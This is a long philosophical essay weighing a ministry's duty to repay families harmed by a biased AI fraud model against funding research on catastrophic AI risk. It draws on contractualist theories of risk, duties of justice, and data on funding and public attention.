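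Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, although about 1,000 children will probably die if it is used. Consider one child, Ann, and suppose that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for her, compared with 8 for the first, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. But Frick prefers the first vaccine to the third, because the third gives 1,000 particular children no chance of survival.

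By this method, the ministry should repay the families, because a parent can object to losing $40,000 and nobody else can object to losing more than $10 worth of safety. The number of people with the smaller claim doesn't matter. The objection is partly to who pays, as with paying for malaria nets out of the Dutch families' compensation, since each person would pay only five cents for the research if everyone who benefits shared the cost.

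Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, raises a serious problem for the ex ante view. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and you can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so comparing people's prospects one by one favours saving Ted, even though few people would let 800 die to save one.

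Frick responds that claims based on people's prospects are only part of morality, and that effects on well-being can decide the case in favour of the 800. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk. Francis thinks Frick's response makes the ex ante part redundant, because an account of well-being that gave the right answers here would be enough by itself. On Frick's response, his theory gives the ministry a reason to repay the families but does not necessarily settle what it should do. The ministry's choice also differs from Francis's case in an important way, because the lottery is certain to kill 800 people while the research will almost certainly save nobody.

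### Comparing outcomes

On the ex post view, the strength of a complaint depends on how badly someone would fare in the outcome, whoever that turns out to be. If doctors use the second vaccine, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. So on this view, doctors should use the first vaccine.

This seems to favour the research, since dying is much worse than losing $40,000. But it matters whether people's risks are independent. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares a ship carrying 1,000 people with a disease that threatens 1,000 people. In both cases you can lower each person's chance of death by one in a thousand, which saves one life in expectation. With the disease, where the risks are independent, you have about a 63% chance of saving at least one person. With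 the ship, you have a 0.1% chance of saving everyone and a 99.9% chance of making no difference.

An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is like the ship. Curran builds her argument on this point, using the case of Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur therefore can't justify himself to the patients by saying that he expects to save 50 others, because he is nearly certain that the research will save no one. Curran concludes that each of the 100 million has a claim against death, but that this claim is discounted so heavily for its improbability that it can't compete with a patient's.

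The same reasoning counts against the ministry's research. If 8 billion people faced separate risks, the research would save about 8,000 of them, and each of those people would have a stronger claim than a parent does. Because the risk is shared, each person's claim to be saved from death is again worth only $10, so the ministry should repay the families.

Some ex post contractualists don't discount for improbability. On their view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of death would defeat a $40,000 debt, just as a one-in-a-million chance would. This brings back the problem of paralysis. In Curran's example, no airline could fly over an island with a single inhabitant, however much time the route saved its passengers. Similarly, the ministry could never repay a debt while it could reduce some fatal risk instead.

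In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes discounting claims for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. There may already be a fact about whether current training methods produce systems people can control, in which case much of the uncertainty is ignorance. The ministry would then have less reason to discount people's claims, but it would still have to decide without knowing that fact.

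### Adding only claims of similar seriousness

Most people think it is better to save ten people from losing the use of all four limbs than to save one from death. They also think that no number of headaches outweighs a death. Limited aggregation is consistent with both judgments. In the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's version, a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the relevant claims on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. On this view, the ministry's decision depends on whether a one-in-a-million chance of death is relevant to a loss of $40,000.

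Curran would say that a claim to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death is not relevant. She adapts a test from Voorhoeve, on which a person's claim is relevant only if they could permissibly refuse to give up what they have at stake to spare the other person. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road and would run a very small risk of being hit by a car if he went to help. It would be wrong for him not to help, so his claim to avoid that risk is irrelevant to the child's claim. A one-in-a-million risk is similarly small. According to Francis, there is roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so the ministry's research removes about as much danger as ten trips. If that danger were the only drawback, it would seem selfish to refuse ten trips that would restore $40,000 to a poor family.

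Francis defends the opposite answer. In the main example, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. You can remove the danger to New York or save the Texans. Francis would protect New York, which saves 800 people in expectation, although this will almost certainly make no difference to anyone there.

Francis reaches this view partly by criticising the ex post approach. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets in a lottery that kills whoever holds the winning ticket. You can stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. On the ex post view you should stop the lottery, because someone will almost certainly die. But if only Bill had a ticket, it would clearly be permissible to prevent the broken fingers. Bill's own risk is the same in both cases. So whether a broken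 finger is relevant to his claim seems to depend on how many other people are in his position, and opponents of aggregation wanted to rule out this kind of reasoning. Francis argues that avoiding both this problem and the one about Ted requires treating small risks of death as relevant to certain deaths. Such risks would then surely be relevant to a loss of $40,000 too, so the ministry would have to count the full $80 billion and fund the research.

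Both answers have a drawback. Francis's view requires letting 100 Texans die to remove a danger that would almost certainly never have materialised. On Curran's approach, claims can suddenly start to count when they become relevant. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. People's claims to the research then become relevant when it lowers their risk by one in 2,500, which is worth $4,000 to each of them. At that point, claims worth $32 trillion count in full, whereas slightly below it none of them count. Curran acknowledges the difficulty of her position and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently require the bystander to save the man on the track and also permit people to work on catastrophic risks.

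### When the research removes a 1% risk

Now suppose that everyone faces a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and the research would remove it completely. It averts 80 million deaths in expectation and gives each person protection worth $100,000. This is more than a parent's $40,000, so the ex ante view now favours the research. The verdict changes when the reduction in risk reaches

$40,000 ÷ $10 million = 0.4%

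or one in 250. Above that level the research improves even the parents' prospects more than repayment would.

| Rule | Risk falls by one in a million | Risk falls by 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Research | Research |
| Ex ante comparison of single claims | Repay | Research |
| Ex post comparison, discounted for improbability | Repay | Research |
| Limited aggregation, tiny risks of death irrelevant | Repay | Research |
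| Limited aggregation, tiny risks of death relevant | Research | Research |

The turning point depends on the assumed value of a life. At $7 million it would be about 0.57%. The $10 million figure also comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and a parent about to lose her home may reasonably prefer $40,000 to the removal of a 1% risk. Even if the bargain is a good one, a debtor isn't entitled to make it with someone else's money. If your employer spends your wages on health insurance without asking, you can complain even if the insurance is worth more than the wages. The table compares how much people stand to gain, but leaves out the parents' right to decide how to use what belongs to them.

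Curran points out that these comparisons depend more on how far the research lowers the risk than on how large the risk is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the research lowers it to 9.9999%, each person still gains only $10 worth of protection. High estimates of the danger therefore do not by themselves justify any particular project. Moreno likewise thinks that someone who rejects aggregation can support work against extinction if it has a high enough chance of success.

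### Bias before it strikes

Comparing a certain wrong with a possible catastrophe slightly understates the relative importance of the catastrophe, because bias is also only a risk until it harms someone. Suppose that before the ministry switched on its fraud model, 200,000 minority families received the benefit, and the model would wrongly cut off 10,000 of them. Each family then faced a 5% chance of losing $40,000, an expected loss of $2,000. This is still 200 times the expected benefit of the AI research to each person, but the ex ante verdict would now change at a risk reduction of one in 5,000 instead of one in 250.

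So the ex ante view gives each family a much weaker claim to have the bias prevented than to have it repaired afterwards, even though the same number of families suffer. Rüger criticises the view for giving so much weight to whether we know who will be harmed. In one of his examples, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25 boxes. Their stronger glass will stop the bullets, but it will shatter and disfigure the people inside. On the ex ante view, you should save Zeta if you can see where she is.

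But suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the weak box (an expected value of 9.62 rather than 9.52). On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill the person inside. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter so much. It is equally strange to think that the ministry has a much weaker reason to prevent an injustice because it doesn't yet know the victims' names.

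Compensation raises a related problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why people harmed by a risky but socially beneficial practice should receive reasonable compensation. Suppose a ministry's benefits model speeds up payments so much that it improves every applicant's prospects, despite a small chance of a wrongful refusal. A family wrongly refused would have no complaint based on its earlier prospects, yet the ministry surely still owes it the benefit. Someone who uses ex ante reasoning to decide which systems to allow therefore needs another account of what is owed to the people those systems harm.

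### Certainty, guilt and the worst off

Critics of spending on AI catastrophe often stress that present wrongs are certain. The calculation already accounts for the catastrophe's uncertainty by valuing a one-in-a-million chance of survival at $10 instead of $10 million. Discounting the claim again for that uncertainty would count it twice.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives certainty a different role. In Zameska's example, you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss of life is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because it may be empty and contractualists owe justification only to people who exist. Zameska concedes that the argument seems to support destroying the box even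 if it might contain a hundred people, which is very hard to accept. The argument doesn't favor the families over the people threatened by AI, because everyone in the ministry's case is known to exist. It would favor both groups over future people who may never be born.

The ministry can check from its own records that it took a family's money, but it can't check whether the research lowers the risk by one in a million. The true effect might be ten times larger, or zero. If the estimate came from people who want the research funded, the ministry has good reason to lower it.

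The ministry's guilt also strengthens the families' claims, because the ministry is holding money that belongs to them. But suppose that withholding one parent's $40,000 would certainly save a stranger's life. Many people would think that the ministry should save the stranger and repay the parent later. On the assumed figures, the life is worth 250 times what the parent is owed, and the research is worth 200 times the whole debt. Since the ratios are so close, guilt doesn't seem enough to explain why people hesitate to fund the research, and the tiny chance of success must explain much of their hesitation.

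Another principle is that the worst off should come first. The families have low incomes and have suffered an injustice, so this principle favours them most clearly when the ministry must choose between them and better-off people who want compensation for similar losses. It favours them less clearly over the 8 billion people at risk from AI. Many of those people are much poorer than anyone who receives a childcare benefit in a rich country, and people who died in a catastrophe would end up worse off than the families. Curran also accepts that if people already face a large risk, their poor prospects might give extra weight to even a small improvement. This could reduce the families' priority in the ex ante comparison but wouldn't remove it, since they face the same danger from AI as everyone else.

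### Harm that nobody can repair

The ministry can still repay the families later, but nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. This is a good reason to fund the research first if it can't wait and the repayment can, but a weaker reason never to repay the families. The value of $10 million per life already reflects that death is permanent, so adding extra value for each irreversible death would again be double counting.

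Extinction would also make any later repair impossible, a loss that the value of individual lives leaves out. After a disaster that killed half of humanity, survivors could still punish those responsible, rebuild institutions and care for orphans. Extinction would leave nobody to do any of this, and the ministry could never pay the families. A society that cares about repairing injustice therefore has a reason to keep repair possible.

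The weight of this reason still depends on probability. The research has a one-in-a-million chance of preserving those conditions, whereas failing to repay the families will certainly leave a wrong unrepaired. Some effects of bias are irreversible too; for example, a parent who dies before the money arrives can never be repaid.

### Whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

The ministry could avoid much of this difficulty by ignoring probabilities as small as one in a million. Such a rule has some appeal, because anyone who always multiplies probabilities by stakes can be exploited. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to justify giving it up. Curran notes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that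 the discounted ex post view avoids this problem, because a tiny chance of a benefit produces only a weak claim.

But small risks add up, and many sensible precautions have only a tiny chance of making a difference each time. A person who ignored the risk on each car trip because it was small would never wear a seat belt.

Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing the 10 million people in a nearby city. A government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the contractualist views she considers favour saving Donald. She accepts that this conclusion is hard to defend.

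Her first solution is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that prepares for many different disasters can reasonably expect to save lives eventually. It would need about 6,000 independent projects as promising as the one at the volcano to have a 95% chance of saving at least one city, or about 3 million like the ministry's research. Curran therefore doubts that this solution can justify typical work on long-run catastrophic risks. She adds that protection against natural disasters often works reliably when a disaster happens, so its chance of saving lives grows over time, whereas people have much less reliable ways of controlling the far future.

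The comparison is less discouraging for AI risks in the next few decades, because different projects can reduce the same danger. If their effects add up, 10,000 projects like the ministry's would lower the risk by a full percentage point, enough for every rule in the table to favour the programme. At $400 million each, the projects would cost $4 trillion, or $500 for every person alive, and give each person protection worth $100,000. A rule that ignored each project's contribution would reject every project, and therefore the whole programme.

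Curran also recognises that judging programmes as a whole creates a problem, because a justified programme can remain justified even after people add a useless project to it. The ministry would therefore still need evidence that its own project contributes something.

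## Who owes which duty, and whether the duties compete

The ministry had to compare the two claims because it held money that could meet either one. Usually the wrongdoer, the maker of the dangerous system and the donor with money to spare are different parties with different duties. An argument that the ministry should repay the families may therefore be no guide to what a foundation should do.

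### Four agents

The parties that might owe these duties include a developer whose products discriminate and also risk catastrophe, an agency that used a biased tool, a government that regulates both kinds of harm, and a foundation that caused neither harm. A researcher choosing what to study is in much the same position as the foundation.

| Agent | What it owes as a matter of justice | What it can do as beneficence |
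|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the discrimination and compensate its victims; take due care against catastrophe or stop building | Pay for research on other companies' systems |
| Agency | Stop using the tool, correct records, repay and apologise | Support AI safety with money it does not owe to anyone |
| Government | Enforce equal treatment, repair its own agencies' wrongs, give residents reasonable protection from catastrophe | Protect people abroad from dangers it did not create |
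| Foundation or researcher | Keep its own promises, wrong nobody, do a fair share to support just institutions | Fund or carry out either kind of work |

The developer has duties of justice concerning both bias and catastrophic risk, so ranking justice above beneficence does not tell it which to perform first. Suppose it has 20 testers and six weeks before a launch, enough time to check a model for bias or for dangerous capabilities, but not both. The deadline is a poor excuse for neglecting either duty, because the developer chose the launch date and can change it. It should delay the launch until the testers have done both checks.

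The argument from justice fits the agency best, because the agency wronged the victims and did not build the systems that might cause a catastrophe. But the state that funds the agency must also pay for whatever protection it owes its residents. So the government, like the developer, faces claims of justice on both sides. Unlike the agency, the government can make others pay. If it requires employers to compensate the applicants they wrong and developers to test their own models, it needs to spend little of its own money on either.

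The foundation has no victims to compensate, so paying the legal costs of people whom a biased tool has rejected is beneficence, just as a grant for AI safety research is. The original argument therefore gives the foundation no special reason to fund work on bias first. This matters because much of the spending on catastrophic AI risk that critics object to comes from foundations and private donors.

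### Doing a fair share

A critic can answer that even people who have wronged nobody have duties of justice. Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty, independent of any promise, to support just institutions and help establish those that do not yet exist. On this view, perhaps the foundation should campaign for better discrimination law before it turns to AI safety.

Valentini argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that this duty demands less than people assume. She imagines a university whose rigid contracts prevent staff from covering for absent colleagues, so students sometimes miss classes. Seventy percent of the staff work for reform and the other 30% do nothing. If the 70% did a little more than their fair share, the reform would succeed. Valentini thinks it may be right for them to do so, but that the students have no claim to the extra effort and that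 their complaint is against the university and the 30%.

She applies the same reasoning to cases with much higher stakes, such as severe poverty. High stakes can make a duty weightier, but they do not give anyone a right to have it performed. So helping beyond one's fair share is a duty of beneficence, unless a contract or role requires more. For example, an official whose job is to inspect hiring software owes the public those inspections, even if colleagues neglect theirs.

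Valentini also accepts the awkward result that the duty can become lighter as injustice becomes more widespread. If so few people will help that reform is bound to fail, justice does not usually require anyone to make a pointless sacrifice. People who think this asks too little of bystanders may prefer a more demanding version of the natural duty, but that version would not favour work on bias either. If AI developers now hold unchecked power over everyone they endanger, institutions that check this power are also among the just arrangements that people ought to help establish.

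### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

A foundation might also owe something because it has profited from an injustice. Daniel Butt defends this idea, known as the beneficiary pays principle, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, arguing that people can acquire duties of corrective justice through benefits they never chose to receive. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, likewise argues that innocent beneficiaries may have an extra reason to help the victims of the injustice that benefited them.

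In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens set a stricter condition. On their view, someone who benefits from a wrong owes its victims something special only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrong. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, she must return it, although she did nothing wrong, because keeping it would sustain the wrong done to John. But if two people meet while sheltering from a terrorist's bomb and later build a profitable business together, they owe the bomb's victims nothing special, because keeping their profits does not sustain the wrong.

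One of their cases closely resembles biased hiring. A law firm's practices disadvantage women in promotion, though nobody can tell which women would have been promoted under fair rules. The men who were promoted owe the women something, perhaps a willingness to go through a fair selection. Once the firm has fully compensated the women and changed its practices, the men no longer have this duty.

Suppose a foundation owns shares in a software vendor and has received $300,000 in dividends from sales of a biased screening tool. If the vendor has compensated nobody, the foundation probably owes the rejected applicants something, and it should not spend that part of its income on AI safety instead. But this does not determine how it should use the rest of its endowment. The same reasoning applies to fortunes made from AI companies. Barry and Wiens count a violated right as a wrongful harm even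 when it leaves the victim no worse off, so an investor might owe something to people whom a developer has unjustly exposed to risk.

### Where the most injustice can be prevented

Someone who owes the victims of injustice nothing in particular may still want to reduce it. In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) argue that everyone has some reason to promote justice for all people, regardless of any relationship to them, and more reason to promote more justice than less, other things being equal. They model this view on effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with the resources they give.

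They treat some reasons of justice as stronger than others. A person has a stringent duty not to steal purses, but perhaps no equally stringent duty to stop other people from stealing them. The ministry therefore cannot leave its own victims unpaid merely because the money would prevent two similar wrongs by someone else. But if you can prevent someone from committing either a few small injustices or many large ones, and the options are otherwise equal, you should prevent the large ones.

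People who campaign against a particular injustice may not welcome the results. Crisp and Pummer compare spending $60,000 on tuition for a relatively poor American at an elite university with giving it to Oxfam to build several schools for hundreds of girls in poor countries. They think that, as far as justice is concerned, there is more reason to give to Oxfam. A foundation that funds work on biased hiring software in rich countries faces the same challenge, since its money might prevent more injustice in a field unrelated to AI.

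A foundation might also prevent more injustice through AI safety. If developers wrong people by exposing them to an unjustified risk, the wrong happens even if no catastrophe follows. A foundation that gets a developer to take a neglected precaution would then prevent an injustice to 8 billion people as well as a possible future harm. The dispute about aggregation still applies, because the wrong to each person may be tiny. Crisp and Pummer do not make this argument. They note only that the activities that reduce existential risk may overlap less with those that best promote justice, depending partly on whether future people fall within the scope of justice.

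They also admit that "justice" may name several things that have no common measure, such as fair treatment by officials and a fair distribution of wealth. A foundation might then be unable to say which of two grants prevents more injustice. Schmidt and Barrett also see a problem with adding up injustices over the long run. Human extinction would minimise injustice, since there can be no injustice without people. The aim of maximising justice would give us a reason to create more people who live under just institutions. Neither result is attractive, so the total amount of justice or injustice cannot be all that matters. These problems weaken the case for maximising justice, but they do not show that AI bias should come first.

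### Competition for attention

Even an agent with both duties has to rank them only if doing more for one means doing less for the other. Häggström points out that whether public attention involves this trade-off depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Critics often assume the trade-off exists. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. If the total stays the same, 20 more articles on catastrophe leave only 40 on present harms. But if the new interest raises the total to 150 and half of those articles are about present harms, present harms get 75.

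Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

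Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

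| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

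Only one change was in the direction critics fear. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which reading about AI safety increased people's support for addressing the problems that AI ethics studies.

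These results count against the idea that a frightening story about the future makes people stop caring about bias. But participants can rate both dangers as very serious, while editors have limited space and must choose which to feature. The experiments also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, not after years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between individual opinion and institutional agendas, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

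There is some evidence that efforts against AI bias and catastrophic AI risk compete for governments' attention. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth dealt with effects on society. A few days earlier, however, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered both discrimination and dangerous models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so in that case neither cause gained at the other's expense.

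### Competition for money

Philanthropic funding gives critics better evidence of an imbalance. The main commitment to present concerns comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. It will spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its subjects include the arts, work, education, democracy and security, so only part of the money is likely to go to work on bias. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the coalition's wider aim as reducing developers' control over the technology.

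Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results. The Bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some money may appear twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
| Macroscopic | No figure | Plans to give $100 million |
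| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million for AI | Plans to give $20–40 million in all |
| Humanity AI (present concerns) | Launched in October | $100 million a year on average |

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the fund's total giving for 2025 at $34.33 million. The table leaves out Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Even without Coefficient Giving, the three safety funders' figures for 2026 total about $300 million, three times Humanity AI's yearly average.

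An imbalance does not show that one cause has taken money from the other. Donors who give to AI safety because they fear extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness or spent the money on themselves. Evidence of diversion would have to include funders that cut their work on present harms to pay for safety. Some funders support both causes. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to meetings of scientists on AI risk, according to its grant page for the *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. That money could have gone to either cause, but it is less than 0.5% of what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year.

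Philanthropy also pays for very little of the repair owed under the argument from justice. The Dutch recovery operation has cost about €6.9 billion, more than twenty times what those three safety funders have given or plan to give in 2026. The state that committed the wrong is paying for it, and no AI safety organisation is competing for that money.

### Whether talk of catastrophe serves companies

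Some critics think the competition is deliberate. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. The billionaire promotes thinkers who worry about the distant harms in order to keep governments from regulating the present ones. They say it is no coincidence that institutes studying existential risk get much of their funding from billionaires who are developing advanced AI.

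Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways companies gain from talk of catastrophic AI risk. It makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It gives executives a leading role in discussions of regulation, and it can lead to burdensome rules that large companies can afford but small rivals cannot. A company can also call for regulation of some future system while avoiding rules about copyright or surveillance today.

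A warning may be true even if a company benefits from giving it. A firm that sells flood barriers benefits from warning about floods, but one has to check the river to find out whether the warning is right. These benefits also do not show that talk of catastrophe *causes* neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the distraction argument and finds weak connections between them. For example, critics say that the talk increased investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have increased investment first and so led more people to worry about catastrophe. Executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

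The charge also fits some people better than others. In 2023 more than 100 AI professors signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft it, reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Companies' direct funding for outside safety research appears fairly modest. The AI Safety Fund, which developers set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But Kaspersen and Wallach are right that much of the philanthropic money comes from technology fortunes, and people who depend on it may be slow to criticise its source. A useful test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would bind it today.

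### Measures that serve both

Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend, as with the American health algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health. AI safety researchers fear the same kind of failure in a far more capable system, which might pursue a measurable substitute for what people wanted. Another cause is pressure to release products before anyone has tested them properly.

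This explanation does not fit the Dutch case. The developers included citizenship in their risk model on purpose, so the model did much of what they intended. Better methods for making systems follow instructions would not have protected the families, because the instructions themselves were bad.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes another connection, that present harms could worsen other existential risks. For example, people who have seen a government wrongly accuse thousands of families may trust its instructions less in an emergency. The paper presents its account as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely such effects are. Until those estimates exist, the proposal is a reason to study the connection, but not to assume that work on bias substantially lowers the risk of extinction.

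The case for shared measures is easier to make. Independent audits can find both kinds of problem if auditors have access to the system and the power to publish their findings, though the tests differ. An auditor might look for bias by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and for dangerous capabilities by checking whether a model can break into a computer network. Bristow and colleagues also mention an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent evaluation, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. This would help someone investigating a biased chatbot as much as someone looking for signs of deception.

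Incident reporting can serve both duties if the law defines incidents broadly enough. A rule that covers only threats of mass death will miss 10,000 wrongful benefit decisions, each of which looks minor on its own. A single office that received both kinds of report might notice a common cause, such as a company that regularly changes its models without retesting them.

Liability works better for bias than for catastrophe, because the victims of bias, and usually the company, still exist when the case comes to court. But liability could also make a developer pay for disasters short of extinction that result from the same carelessness, and an insurer that expected to cover those payments would have a reason to demand precautions in advance.

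Some of Brauner and Chan's other proposals do more about one problem than the other. They want governments to monitor large uses of computing power, which could reveal that a company was training a very capable model but would have missed the much simpler Dutch risk model. They also want meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, which is relevant to both bias and catastrophic risk. In the Dutch case, officials who could not see why a family had a high score were poor protection against bias, and people may be no better at supervising a system that outthinks them.

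### Where a choice remains

Expertise is harder to share than an inspection power. A discrimination lawyer cannot easily switch to testing models for help with biological weapons, so those two kinds of work hardly compete for her time, but they do compete for the time of a machine-learning researcher who could do either. Experts also do not divide neatly into two groups. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its panel to choose three main concerns out of 24 for the years to 2030, only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power came next with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%.

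Legislators can address both bias and catastrophic risk in one bill, as the European Union did in its AI Act, but they may still have to bargain. Suppose a safety bill can pass only if its sponsors drop a right for job applicants to challenge automated rejections. The sponsors could try to pass that right separately, but if they would probably fail, they are giving up protection for some people to get it for others.

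The duties can conflict over openness even when there is plenty of money. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), any researcher can examine it for bias. But anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Giving approved auditors private access would avoid much of this conflict, though the developer or the government would then decide whom to approve.

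A foundation with $1 million left and two good applications can fund either the legal costs of rejected job applicants or a project on controlling advanced AI. Unless it has made a promise or profited from one of the wrongs, neither group has a right to the money. It can consider how much each project would achieve, how likely it is to succeed and who else might pay. A regulator with one vacancy has less freedom, because it owes residents protection from both dangers and must be able to justify any gap it leaves in that protection.
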